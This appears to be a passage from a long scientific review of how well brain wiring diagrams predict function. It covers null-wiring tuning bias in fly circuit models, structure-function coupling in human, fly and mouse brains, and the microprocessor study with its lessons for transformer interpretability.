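| Protocol | How the researcher sets the parameters | Question it answers |
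|---|---|---|
| Transferred tuning | Keep the settings at which the real wiring works, and use them for the null wiring too | Do parameters tuned for one wiring suit another? |
| Separate tuning | Find the best settings for each wiring on its own | Which wiring can perform better? |
| Constrained tuning | Tune each wiring separately, but only within ranges that physiological data allow | Which wiring performs better with parameters the animal could have? |

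Liu describes transferred tuning as current practice. Shiu and colleagues used it for their shuffled fly brain, whereas Creamer and colleagues refitted the weights of their shuffled worm network.

To compare the protocols, Liu ran each model at hundreds of randomly sampled parameter settings, with both real and null wiring. For transferred tuning, Liu averaged the difference between the two wirings over all settings where the real wiring met a behavioural criterion. For the other two protocols, Liu compared each wiring's average over its five best settings.

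### The selection bias

Transferred tuning can favour the real wiring even if wiring makes no difference. Suppose that, at a random parameter setting, the real wiring scores S_R and the null wiring scores S_N. Both scores have mean m and standard deviation σ. Their correlation ρ is positive because a setting that suits one network tends to suit the other. The researcher keeps only the fraction p of settings at which S_R reaches a threshold c.

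If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, the expected score of the null wiring at a given setting is

m + ρ(S_R − m),

so the expected difference between the two is (1 − ρ)(S_R − m). We now need the average of S_R − m over the settings that passed. Let α = (c − m)/σ be the threshold in standard deviations above the mean, and let φ be the standard normal density. The average of a standard normal variable, given that it exceeds α, is

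λ = φ(α)/p.

S_R therefore averages σλ above its mean, and the spurious advantage is

σ(1 − ρ)λ.

For example, if σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and the pass rate is 20%, the threshold lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, where φ is 0.28, so λ = 0.28/0.2 = 1.4. At the settings that passed, the real wiring averages 0.14 above its mean and the null wiring only 0.07, so the real wiring appears better by 0.07 although neither is better. A stricter criterion increases this spurious advantage, to about 0.10 at a pass rate of 5%. The advantage disappears if ρ = 1, because every setting then suits both networks equally.

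Separate tuning does not have this bias. If wiring makes no difference, the five best scores have the same distribution for both networks.

The formula assumes that researchers select on the score itself. If they select on something else, such as how well the model learns before a memory test, the bias depends on how closely that criterion tracks the difference between the two scores. To measure the bias, Liu took several networks shuffled in the same way, labelled one "real" as a placebo, and compared it with the others. The placebo scored higher on average for all six kinds of shuffle, by 0.015 to 0.18. A general version of the formula predicted these values to within 40%. The bias was largest where only 10% of the settings met the selection criterion.

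### Learning in the mushroom body

In the fly's mushroom body, the Kenyon cells that recognise smells connect to output neurons that influence whether the fly approaches or avoids a smell. Reward and punishment activate different groups of dopamine neurons, which change these connections as the fly learns. Liu built a model of this circuit from FlyWire synapse counts, taught it 60 smells in sequence and measured the fraction it still classified correctly at the end. Guessing would give 0.5.

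These are the differences in score between the real wiring and two kinds of null wiring. One mixes up the targets of the reward and punishment dopamine neurons, and the other exchanges the outputs of Kenyon cells:

| Wiring shuffled | Transferred tuning | Separate tuning | Constrained tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and punishment dopamine | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Kenyon-cell outputs | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

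Keeping reward and punishment dopamine separate helped under every protocol, and the mixed version did not do better at any parameter setting. The real Kenyon-cell outputs still did better than shuffled ones when each was tuned separately, which is the usual way to make such comparisons fair in machine learning, but they did worse once Liu restricted the parameters to realistic values.

One parameter, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype, explains most of the reversal. This subtype makes up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. In Liu's model, its connections are less useful for the task than those of other subtypes, so the real wiring performs worse when more of the active cells are α′β′. The null wiring mixes outputs across subtypes, so its performance hardly depends on which subtype is active. Shuffling the cells only within each subtype had little effect, which means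 the claim concerns the subtypes and not the wiring of individual cells.

Experiments suggest that α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, so Liu required their share of active cells to exceed 17.7%. But the model with the real wiring learned well at only 26 of the 105 settings that met this constraint. Someone who adjusts the model until it learns will therefore usually end up with a share below 17.7%, where the real wiring looks better.

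Published calcium imaging gives an estimate of the actual share. A smell activates about 10% of the 1,771 αβ cells, 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells and 7% of the 2,489 γ cells, so the α′β′ share is

275 / (177 + 275 + 174) = 0.44.

When Liu ran the model at shares around this value, the real wiring met the learning criterion at 1 of 120 settings and scored 0.51, barely above guessing. The two kinds of network with shuffled outputs met it at 34% and 28% of settings. This is weak evidence that a fly would learn better with scrambled outputs, because real flies do learn smells. The model probably lacks something, such as inhibition that differs between subtypes, or the imaging and the simulated task may not correspond closely enough.

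A model can also fall in the favourable range without tuning. When Liu removed the differences in excitability between subtypes, α′β′ cells made up only 2 to 8% of the active cells, and the real wiring did better than shuffled wiring under every protocol that could still be applied.

The reversal recurred in a second run with new parameter settings and new shuffles, where transferred tuning gave +0.12 and constrained tuning gave −0.07. Only 11 settings in that run met both the learning criterion and the constraint, so the size of the negative effect is uncertain.

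### A mirrored visual system

Flyvis, a model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits, has 734 parameters that were not measured and are set by training. A comparison can favour the real wiring if both networks start from parameter values trained on that wiring. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) started flyvis and a randomly wired version from such values, and after five training steps the error was 0.184 lower with the real wiring. The gap vanished when both networks started from the same random values. The real network had also been less active than the random one, but most of that difference disappeared with the random start, and the rest disappeared when the comparison network was shuffled in a way that kept each node's number of connections.

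Dhiman trained for only five or ten steps, compared with about 250,000 for the original models, so the result is weak evidence about what either wiring can eventually learn. The degree-preserving null was also mild, since its 250,000 swaps left about two thirds of the network's 1.5 million connections untouched.

Liu tested longer training on a null wiring with a known good solution. This wiring mirrors the connectome by reversing the spatial offset of every connection, so an input from the column above a neuron now comes from the column below. This is the same as rotating the whole network by 180°, so with the same parameters, the mirrored network processes a film as the real one would process the film turned upside down. If the decoder also reverses the directions it reports, the error should be close to the original. Liu calculated this error exactly, and the median was 5.36, compared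 with 5.25 for the real wiring.

Liu also made a spatially shuffled connectome, which keeps the number of synapses between each pair of cell types but scrambles their positions. That should damage motion detection, which depends on comparing neighbouring points. The table gives the median errors of five models that started from parameters trained on the real wiring. Always answering "no movement" gives an error of 5.77.

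| Wiring | No retraining | 2,000 further steps | 20,000 further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.33 |
| Mirrored | 7.01 | 5.71 | 5.60 |
| Spatially shuffled | 5.74 | 5.50 | 5.47 |

Without retraining, the mirrored network did worse than predicting "no movement" every time, because its decoder processed the reversed signals as if they were normal. In all 50 published models, the mirrored wiring ranked below the average of the spatial shuffles. Retraining narrowed the gap, but the mirrored wiring still ranked lower, even though it could have reached 5.36.

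Liu's explanation is that some parameters affect the error only slightly, so training changes them slowly. In gradient descent with step size η, near a minimum where the error is roughly quadratic, each step multiplies the excess error along a direction with curvature h by (1 − ηh)². If ηh = 0.01, 13% of the excess remains after 100 steps. If ηh = 0.0001, 98% remains. The mirrored network starts far from its own solution, so it may have to move far along such shallow directions. This remains a hypothesis because Liu did not measure the curvature in flyvis, which also uses a different training method.

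Training one model for 100,000 further steps was inconclusive. The mirrored network finished ahead of the shuffled one, but the real network had worsened from 5.14 to 5.61, and the ranking depended on when Liu stopped the training. The fair test would be to train every wiring from random values until it stops improving. Liu tried this with the real wiring but reached only 5.59, worse than most of the published models, and did not try the null wirings. We still don't know whether the fly's wiring makes flyvis better at its task.

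### The fly's compass

The evidence that wiring matters is stronger in the circuit that tracks the fly's heading. Its EPG neurons form a ring, and PEN neurons move a "bump" of activity around the ring as the fly turns. Δ7 neurons inhibit the side of the ring opposite the bump. The bump persists in darkness, so the circuit must store the heading without visual input. Theorists call a network that can hold a bump at any position a ring attractor.

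Liu modelled 155 of these neurons at 400 settings of six parameters, including the overall strengths of excitation and inhibition. The network with the real wiring held a bump at 42% of the settings. This fell to 10% when Liu shuffled the connections between EPG and PEN neurons, and to 5% when Liu shuffled the Δ7 outputs. Networks with more general rewiring never held a bump.

With separate tuning, the real wiring scored 0.88 for memory, compared with 0.70 for the PEN shuffle, 0.75 for the Δ7 shuffle and less than 0.29 for general rewiring. So the real wiring does better with either kind of tuning, but transferred tuning exaggerates the difference. The advantage over the Δ7 shuffle is 0.42 with transferred tuning and only 0.13 with separate tuning. The third protocol can't be applied here because there are no measurements for it.

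Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025), in *From Synapses to Dynamics*, asked how little a modeller has to add to the same circuit's wiring to make it work. A ring attractor needs finely balanced connections, but the measured ones depart noticeably from an ideal, symmetrical ring. The team estimated the missing parameters for whole cell types instead of for individual neurons or synapses. With this small amount of tuning, the irregular wiring was enough for the network to hold a heading and update it accurately over a range of turning speeds.

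Whether the real wiring is also necessary depends on how much tuning the modeller allows. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained compass networks to remember a heading, with an adjustable gain for each cell type or for each of 434 neurons. Thoroughly shuffled networks could also remember a heading. With one gain per neuron, their error after 200 steps was 4 to 7°, compared with 4 to 5° for the real wiring. With one gain per cell type, the shuffled networks were more accurate, with errors of 4 to 9° compared with about 18°, although only two real networks of each kind trained successfully in this pilot.

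The shuffled networks stored the heading on a distorted loop instead of a round ring. Yad and Nabila also trained the readout that converts activity into an angle, so it could learn to decode the distorted loop, much as a trained decoder did with a worm's brain in a fly's body. Liu adjusted only six parameters and read each angle from the network's own layout. The claim that a compass needs the real wiring therefore holds for models with few adjustable parameters and a fixed readout.

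### Errors in the wiring diagram

All these comparisons assume the connectome is correct. Yad and Nabila checked this assumption by comparing the compass circuits of four flies, along with alternative reconstructions of the same flies. For each pair of cell types, they plotted the distribution of connections by the angle between the two connected neurons' positions on the ring. They measured how much these distributions differed between two reconstructions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

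| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Same fly, different filtering of weak connections | 0.022–0.038 |
| Same fly, different synapse-detection software | 0.084–0.090 |
| Same fly, two releases with different proofreading | 0.000 and 0.104 |
| Different flies | 0.108–0.212 |

Switching the synapse detector changed the measured wiring by about 80% of the smallest difference between two flies. With other distance measures, the figure was between 56% and 115%. The detector test used only one fly, and one of its two detectors is an older program. Most of the comparisons between flies also mix real differences with differences in method, so they don't show how much individual flies vary.

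Errors of this size matter when comparing a connectome with null wiring, because they are about as large as some deliberate rewiring. In an earlier study by Yad, moving 10% of the connections, all non-reciprocal, raised the compass model's error from 1.7° to 13.4°. That rewiring measures 0.098 on the scale above, less than the distance between the two releases of one fly's connectome.

The trained networks were even more fragile than this suggests. Their error was at most 1.6° on the wiring they trained on, but 10 to 28° after a 1% change in all the weights. When Yad and Nabila moved a network's parameters to another fly's wiring, the median error was 82 to 92°, close to the 90° expected from guessing. Networks also failed on another reconstruction of the same fly, so this does not show that the flies' compasses work differently. Training with added noise and then refitting about 30 gains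 reduced the error to 8° when only the filtering differed, but the error stayed around 60° when the synapse detector or the fly changed.

### Null models for transformers

Researchers who study transformers don't have to deal with reconstruction errors or missing physiology, but they still have to choose what to compare a model's structure with. *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports no transformer experiments, but it recommends that researchers state which null model they used and which behavioural quantity a graph is supposed to predict, in addition to the graph's nodes, edges and prompts.

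The paper proposes one way to calculate edges from derivatives. For an upstream component A and a downstream component B, let J(x) be the Jacobian of B's coordinates with respect to A's on prompt x. The edge's strength is the sum of the squared entries of J(x), averaged over the prompts.

A gated MLP neuron, a type common in current language models, shows why the prompts matter. Its output is f(g) × u, where g and u are two different weighted sums of the residual stream. Suppose f leaves positive numbers unchanged, and A writes in a direction that raises g by 0.5 and lowers u by 1 for each unit of A's activity. While g is positive, the derivative of the neuron's output with respect to A is

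0.5u − g.

This is 0 on a prompt with g = 1 and u = 2, so a small change in A has no effect there. It is 1 on a prompt with g = 1 and u = 4. The edge strength over the two prompts is (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5, and a different set of prompts would give a different strength from the same weights. Squaring also discards the sign, so a component that excites another can have the same edge strength as one that inhibits it.

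One of the paper's eight proposed tests is whether a transformer has a rich club of densely interconnected hubs, like the one in the worm's signalling map. Researchers could treat attention heads as the nodes and measure the edges with activation patching. They would take the heads with more than k connections, calculate what share of the possible connections among them exist, and divide it by the same share in degree-preserving null networks. If 45 of 90 possible connections exist and the null networks average 36, the ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The hypothesis fails if the ratio is no greater than 1, or if the well-connected heads overlap with the heads that matter for behaviour no more than expected by chance.

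According to the paper, the null networks should also preserve the order of the layers. Ordinary degree-preserving swaps could connect a late head to an earlier one, which is impossible within a single pass through a transformer. A difference between the real network and such a null might then come only from connections that the shuffle should not have created, as with Park's shortcuts from smell to movement.

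## Wiring compared with correlated activity in humans, mice and fly brain regions

Nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole human brain, so researchers estimate its wiring with diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along bundles of nerve fibres than across them, so software can trace the likely course of the bundles and count the traced lines that join each pair of regions. The count does not show which way signals travel, or whether they excite or inhibit.

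Researchers measure activity with functional MRI, which records slow changes in blood oxygen that follow the firing of nearby neurons, usually while the person lies still with no task. They then correlate the signals of each pair of regions. The match between these correlations and the fibre map is called structure-function coupling. It is far from perfect, but much better than in the worm, where correlations between single neurons were unrelated to the synapse counts.

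### Fibre tracts and resting activity in people

Honey, Sporns and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting human resting-state functional connectivity from structural connectivity*, scanned five men with both methods. They divided the cortex into 66 anatomical regions and also, more finely, into 998 patches of about 1.5 cm² each. They then correlated the strength of the fibre link between two areas with the correlation of their activity:

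| Pairs included | 66 regions | 998 patches |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Only pairs with a consistent fibre link | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The two maps share 44% of their variation for regions and 13% for patches (the squares of the figures in the first row).

Distance alone could produce such a match. Neighbouring regions have more fibres between them, and their signals are also more alike, partly because blood drainage blurs the image. When Honey and colleagues removed the part of the activity correlations that distance predicts, the match for the 66 regions fell to 0.47. Surgery provides more direct evidence. Correlations between the hemispheres almost disappear immediately after surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between them.

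Inferring wiring from activity works badly. The 998-patch map has about 3,000 unlinked pairs for every 100 linked ones. A threshold low enough to catch 80 of those 100 links also catches more than 40% of the unlinked pairs, or over 1,200 false alarms, so only about 6% of the inferred links are real. Poor scanning is only part of the reason, because when Honey and colleagues simulated a cortex whose couplings were exactly the measured fibres, still only 28% of the inferred links were real.

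Many of the false alarms come from indirect paths. For pairs of patches with no direct link but at least one two-step path, the team added up the products of the link strengths along all such paths, as the W² term does in a linear network. This sum correlated at 0.29 with the pairs' functional connectivity, and distance did not explain the correlation. *Structural optimality and neurogenetic expression mediate functional dynamics in the human brain* also uses longer paths to predict resting correlations, by taking powers of the wiring matrix. It relies on earlier work in which accuracy stopped improving after the fifth power. That plateau is weak evidence about how far signals travel, because high powers of a matrix resemble one another and so add little new information.

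### Variation across regions, states and measurements

The match between wiring and correlated activity varies across the cortex. Honey and colleagues' simulation reproduced the activity correlations best along the inner surface, where the fibre links are dense. It largely missed correlations involving the lateral parietal cortex, which is on the outer side but belongs to the same resting network. The wiring map may be incomplete there, since tracing software has difficulty with fibres that cross a large bundle at right angles, and tracer studies have found connections that the scans barely show. The match is also weaker in some areas that expanded late in human evolution, including parts of the temporal lobe.

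The match between wiring and correlated activity also has to vary with what the person is doing. Fibres hardly change from one day to the next, but correlations can rearrange within a few hundred milliseconds. Some networks of correlated regions appear mainly at rest while others appear during tasks, so one wiring matrix cannot match all of these patterns equally well.

Even in the same person, the results of two resting scans differ, with correlations between sessions ranging from 0.38 to 0.69 at the finer resolution. As in the worm, this variation limits the score of even a perfect prediction. If two sessions correlate at 0.5, the highest correlation a perfect prediction can have with either one is √0.5, or about 0.71. An r of 0.4 or 0.5 in one person is less disappointing when compared with 0.71 than with 1.

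The choice of structural measure also matters. *Predicting MEG resting-state functional connectivity from microstructural information* uses magnetic recordings, which track electrical activity much faster than blood-oxygen measurements do. The relationship between wiring and activity varied greatly with how the fibre links were weighted. The number of traced lines and a measure of myelin, the fibres' insulation, predicted correlated activity best.

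### Regions of the fly brain

Turner, Mann and Clandinin (2021) compared connections between regions of the fruit fly's central brain with calcium recordings of other flies at rest. The connections came from synapses in an electron-microscope connectome rather than from estimated tracts. Across 37 regions the correlation was 0.74. Indirect pathways helped to explain the activity here too. The mushroom body and the central complex, which contains the fly's compass, were more correlated with other regions than their direct connections would predict. Turner (2020) released the matrices in *Drosophila central brain connectivity*, along with a second pair for a finer division of the brain.

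The fly's correlation of 0.74 is not much higher than the 0.66 for human regions, even though the fly's wiring data are much better. The species and recording methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but errors in the human tracts are probably not the main reason the human correlation is not higher.

The number of regions has a clearer effect. *Functional connectivity, structural connectivity, and inter-individual variability in Drosophila melanogaster* compares fly maps at many resolutions and reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.81 with about 50 regions and 0.60 to 0.67 with about 1,000. One of the two methods of drawing the regions grouped points by distance alone, ignoring anatomical boundaries, so a high correlation doesn't require regions that match the brain's natural parts. In its assessment of the paper's first version, the journal eLife called the evidence incomplete and asked for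 a more thorough analysis.

### Why coarse maps agree better

Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose the wiring between two cells is S = B + s and the correlation of their activity is F = B + f. B is the same for every pair of cells that joins a given pair of regions, and it has variance 1 across region pairs. The terms s and f belong to the individual pair of cells, are independent of each other, and have variance 4. The correlation between S and F across pairs of cells is then

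1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

Now average over 100 pairs of cells for each pair of regions. The variances of s and f fall to 0.04, B stays as it was, and the correlation becomes

1 / (1 + 0.04) = 0.96.

The regional maps of wiring and activity agree almost perfectly, but within any pair of regions the wiring between two cells does not predict their activity. Real cells are not independent, so averaging over them raises the correlation less than it does here. Even so, wiring and activity can be highly correlated between regions even when they are unrelated between the cells inside them.

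Coarse nodes also hide indirect paths. If cell A1 excites A2, and A2 excites B1, a map of cells has no direct link from A1 to B1, but a map that groups A1 and A2 into region A shows a direct link from region A to region B.

A third advantage is that regions are easier to line up between individuals. Honey and colleagues found that averaging across people removed less noise from the 998-patch maps than from the 66-region maps, because cortical folds differ from person to person and small patches do not line up exactly. The fly studies likewise combine one animal's wiring with other animals' activity. No two mammals have matching neurons, so researchers who want to compare individual neurons need to map wiring and activity in the same tissue.

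### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was useless for neuroscientists to ask for things like the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project came fairly close to getting both. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, which come from one mouse. The mouse watched videos with its head fixed while a microscope recorded calcium signals from an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons over 14 sessions. The team then cut the same tissue, a block of about 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 mm, into nearly 28,000 slices and photographed them over six months. Software traced more than 200,000 cells and detected 524 million synapses.

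The researchers still had to match the recorded neurons to the traced cells. Experts marked about 2,900 landmarks, which were cell bodies and blood vessels visible in both sets of images. They used these to align the two volumes with an average error of 3.8 micrometres, close enough for people to match 15,439 neurons by hand. As a check, Bae and colleagues compared recordings of visually responsive neurons that had appeared in several sessions. Recordings that experts had independently matched to the same cell resembled each other more than recordings of adjacent cells did.

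Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the hand-matched neurons to test whether cells with similar responses connect more often, a pattern called "like-to-like". They mainly measured signal correlation, which is how closely two neurons' responses to the same videos correlate. Unlike a resting correlation, it depends on what the animal sees. Each session repeated only six clips, too few for a good estimate, so the team estimated it with a "digital twin", an artificial network trained to predict each neuron's responses and described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. The main results also held with the recorded responses.

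### Controls for proximity

A synapse can form only where an axon meets a dendrite, and neighbouring cells may have similar responses anyway, so a like-to-like pattern could arise from geometry alone. Ding and colleagues took 148 neurons with hand-corrected axons. For each neuron, they sorted other cells into three groups: cells on which its axon formed a synapse, cells whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the axon without a synapse, and cells in the same area whose dendrites never came that close.

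Signal correlations were highest for the connected cells, lower for the near misses and lowest for the rest. This held within the primary visual cortex, within the higher visual areas, and in both directions between them. So axons tend to run near cells with responses similar to those of their own cell, and tend to form synapses with the more similar of those cells.

Comparison with the near misses also exposed a false positive. In the upper layers of the primary visual cortex, connected cells preferred similar edge orientations, as earlier studies had reported, but unconnected cells within reach were just as similar, probably because this piece of cortex happens to favour certain orientations.

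The digital twin let the team separate what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons ran longer beside the dendrites of neurons similar to their own in either respect, but the number of synapses per millimetre of shared path increased only with similarity in what the neurons respond to.

These effects are reliable but small. Larger synapses tended to join more similar cells, but the reported correlation was 0.032, which explains 0.1% of the variation. The P value given for the 6,608 connected pairs, 4 × 10⁻²¹, would fit a correlation nearer 0.12, so the two statistics may come from different versions of the calculation. Even a correlation of 0.12 would explain less than 2% of the variation. In a typical fully corrected neuron, 43% of the axon's ends inside the volume were untraceable, so some synapses were missed. Some connected pairs were therefore counted as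 controls, which makes the measured effects somewhat weaker than the true ones.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) confirms the rule with a different measure of similarity, based on the images that the model predicts will excite each neuron. It uses 706 connected pairs and the same kind of proximity control. But the pairs come from the same mouse, so these data don't show how much the rule varies between animals.

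Neither study shows what the like-to-like synapses do for the mouse, because neither removed any. Ding and colleagues instead removed connections from an artificial recurrent network of 1,000 units, which they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. A similar like-to-like pattern had emerged during training. Deleting like-to-like connections reduced accuracy more than deleting random connections of the same strength.

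### From an average rule to one cell

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cells near an axon respond like the axon's own neuron, and that the axon connects to 6% of those and 3% of the others. Similar cells are then twice as likely to receive a synapse, a much stronger preference than the mouse data suggest. The axon still contacts 12 similar cells and 24 dissimilar ones, so someone who guessed the neuron's response from a randomly chosen partner would be wrong two times out of three.

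Each input is a weak clue to what a cortical neuron responds to, but the neuron has thousands of inputs, and their average might reveal it if all of them were identified and recorded. The present data cover far fewer. The 6,608 pairs are spread over about 3,900 receiving cells, an average of fewer than two recorded inputs per cell, and none of the recorded cells is inhibitory.

Averaging over a neuron's targets has a different weakness. Ding and colleagues found that the targets of one neuron resemble each other more than the like-to-like rule predicts. If they cluster around a response other than the neuron's own, averaging over more targets gives a more precise estimate of that response instead of the neuron's.

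Using the rule to predict what a cell responds to also requires some recordings to start from. Because the rule concerns similarity, synapses alone could at best sort cells into groups with similar responses, without showing whether a group responds to vertical edges or to something else.

### Cells, cell types and regions as nodes

A claim that wiring predicts activity therefore needs to specify what the nodes are. Even in the "high-resolution" human map, each patch contains more than ten million neurons. Papo and Buldú think treating nodes as identical may be acceptable for estimating how information spreads, but can mislead at scales where the nodes themselves process information.

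Cell types are often a useful compromise. In Liu's mushroom-body model, the subtypes of Kenyon cell mattered, but the wiring of individual cells within a subtype hardly did.

Merging too many neurons into one node can raise the agreement between wiring and activity while removing what a researcher wants to explain. A node that pooled the fly's four T4 subtypes would respond to motion in every direction, so its activity couldn't show which way an edge was moving, however well it matched the wiring.

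## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

When a prediction from a brain's wiring fails, the cause could always be missing data, such as data on peptides in the worm or electrical synapses in the fly. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ruled this out by studying a computer chip, the MOS 6502, as if it were a brain. They had its complete wiring and could record every part of it. They also knew what a correct explanation would look like, because the chip was designed by people.

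### What was known about the chip

The 6502 ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's VCS games console. The Visual6502 project removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect. A simulation based on this diagram runs real video games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

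A transistor in this chip is a switch. A high voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between the other two. Engineers combine a few transistors into a logic gate, logic gates into an adder, and so on up to the modules a textbook would name. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and the instruction decoder turns it into signals that switch other modules on and off. The registers each hold one byte, and the arithmetic logic unit adds and subtracts. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard neuroscience analyses would lead towards this description.

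The chip's "behaviours" were three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation covered ten seconds of each. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and had no game controls.

### Analysing the wiring and the recordings

The wiring analysis used a method from Jonas and Kording (2014), *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*. It extends the stochastic block model, which sorted the worm's neurons into modules, by also using the distance between cells. When applied to 950 cells from a mouse retina, the method produced groups that broadly matched anatomists' classes.

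In the part of the chip that contains three of the registers, one group of transistors stored a digital state. Two others were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled when the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. A chip designer would recognise these groups, so the wiring alone revealed real structure. But Jonas and Kording needed the original schematics to work out what each group did, and they judged that the result fell far short of explaining how the processor works.

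Jonas and Kording then treated each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Neuroscientists call this kind of plot a tuning curve. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, much like neurons in the visual system. None of the five they displayed has a direct role in setting the brightness. Their tuning probably arose because the chip does different things at different stages of a game.

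Most pairs in a random sample of 64 transistors were only weakly correlated, which suggests that they switch independently. But a model that assumed independence badly mispredicted how many would switch on together. Weak correlations can add up in this way. If each pair of n equally variable units has correlation ρ, the variance of their total activity is

1 + (n − 1)ρ

times what it would be if they were independent. With 64 units and a correlation of only 0.05, that is 4.15 times. Recordings from brains show the same combination, and neuroscientists often hope that it will reveal how neurons interact. The chip produces it with nothing but simple switches.

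Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, as a brain scan averages over neurons. The averages showed rhythms that differed between regions, as in brains. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation.

Granger causality, which infers that one signal influences another if it helps predict it, gave mixed results on these regional averages. It correctly indicated that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. In *Donkey Kong* it wrongly suggested communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. Jonas and Kording also had the advantage of placing their recording sites in modules they already knew, whereas finding the modules would be a large part of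 the work in a brain.

For dimensionality reduction, "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activity of all the transistors as a weighted sum of a few patterns over time, with no negative values. It used six patterns, because that number was the easiest to interpret, and compared them with 25 signals of known purpose. Two patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real parts of the design, but they reveal little about what the chip computes. The comparison also required knowing beforehand what the signals were for.

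### Removing one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording then disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still produced its first image.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

Each transistor does a small, general job that some programs need and others do not. For this reason, Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that some of the 186 transistors are "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

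For example, a NAND gate contains two transistors in series and outputs 0 only when both of its inputs, a and b, are 1. If the transistor for b is stuck on, the output depends only on a, and it is wrong only when a is 1 and b is 0. Suppose a simple adder uses this gate to decide whether to carry a 1 from the lowest binary digit. It will now carry by mistake whenever the first number is odd and the second is even, which makes the answer too large by 2. The sum 3 + 2 comes out as 7, but 2 + 3, 3 + 1 and 2 + 2 are still correct. A game that never adds an odd first number and an even second number will start normally. Another game, such as Donkey Kong, may crash, although the faulty transistor does nothing specific to that game.

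The number of such transistors also depends on how many games the experimenter tries. Suppose that each game needs each transistor in some group with probability ½, independently of the other games. With three games, 3/8 of the group will stop exactly one game and 3/8 will stop exactly two, which is roughly the balance between 186 and 200. With ten games, the share that stop exactly one is

10 × (½)¹⁰ ≈ 1%,

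so the 186 would shrink to about five. Real games are not independent, and some transistors are rarely needed, so a few of the 1,565 that seemed unnecessary would probably stop one of the new games. The list of "transistors for one game" would change either way, with no change to the chip.

### Why complete data were not enough

The wiring diagram and the known behaviour of a single transistor are enough to simulate the chip perfectly. The chip's wiring diagram therefore passes the kind of test that the worm's wiring diagram failed, but the analyses still left out almost everything an engineer would want to know.

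The gap was in the level of description. Jonas and Kording use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. The wiring and recordings are complete at the physical level, but "adder" and "register" describe the procedure, and identifying them also requires knowing what the voltages represent. For example, eight wires represent a number only when read as eight binary digits, and a list of connections does not show that they should be read that way. The standard analyses looked for and found groups, correlations and rhythms, but none looked for this kind of structure.

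An explanation also has to be shorter than the data, as well as accurate. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to the chip study, defines reverse engineering as "faithful summarization". This excludes a list of 3,510 transistors because it is too long, and "this transistor is for *Donkey Kong*" because it is wrong. The rule for binary addition meets both requirements, since it takes a few lines and covers all 65,536 rows of a complete table of what an adder does with two 8-bit numbers.

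A perfect simulation is enough to predict what the chip will do next. But it does not show which details could change without affecting the result, and it does not help with another chip that adds numbers using a different arrangement of transistors. Someone who knows that a module is an adder can answer both kinds of question.

Interpretability researchers have a similar goal. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", traces the term's first explicit definition to Elhage and colleagues, who compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The weights correspond to the compiled program, so researchers who have all the weights still need to work out a readable account of what they compute.

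Seol (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Giant Hippocampus* that if the chip resists interpretation, adding complexity cannot help. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, nearly eight orders of magnitude more than the chip's transistor count. But engineers fully understand the 6502. The microprocessor study shows that certain methods fail on it, and a method that succeeded on the chip might or might not work at a larger scale.

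### The replies, applied to transformers

The study divided neuroscientists. When Jonas presented it at a workshop, some people said they had thought of the same idea years before, while others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Several of the criticisms are about the experiments rather than the comparison with a brain.

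Jonas and Kording used only three games as inputs and observed little more than the chip starting them up. They acknowledge that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Researchers can easily avoid this problem with a transformer, because they can write as many prompts as they like and change one word at a time. If they test too few, they may still mistake a general component for a specialised one. For example, if removing a component ruins a French prompt but not an English or German one, the component may do a general job that only the French prompt happened to require.

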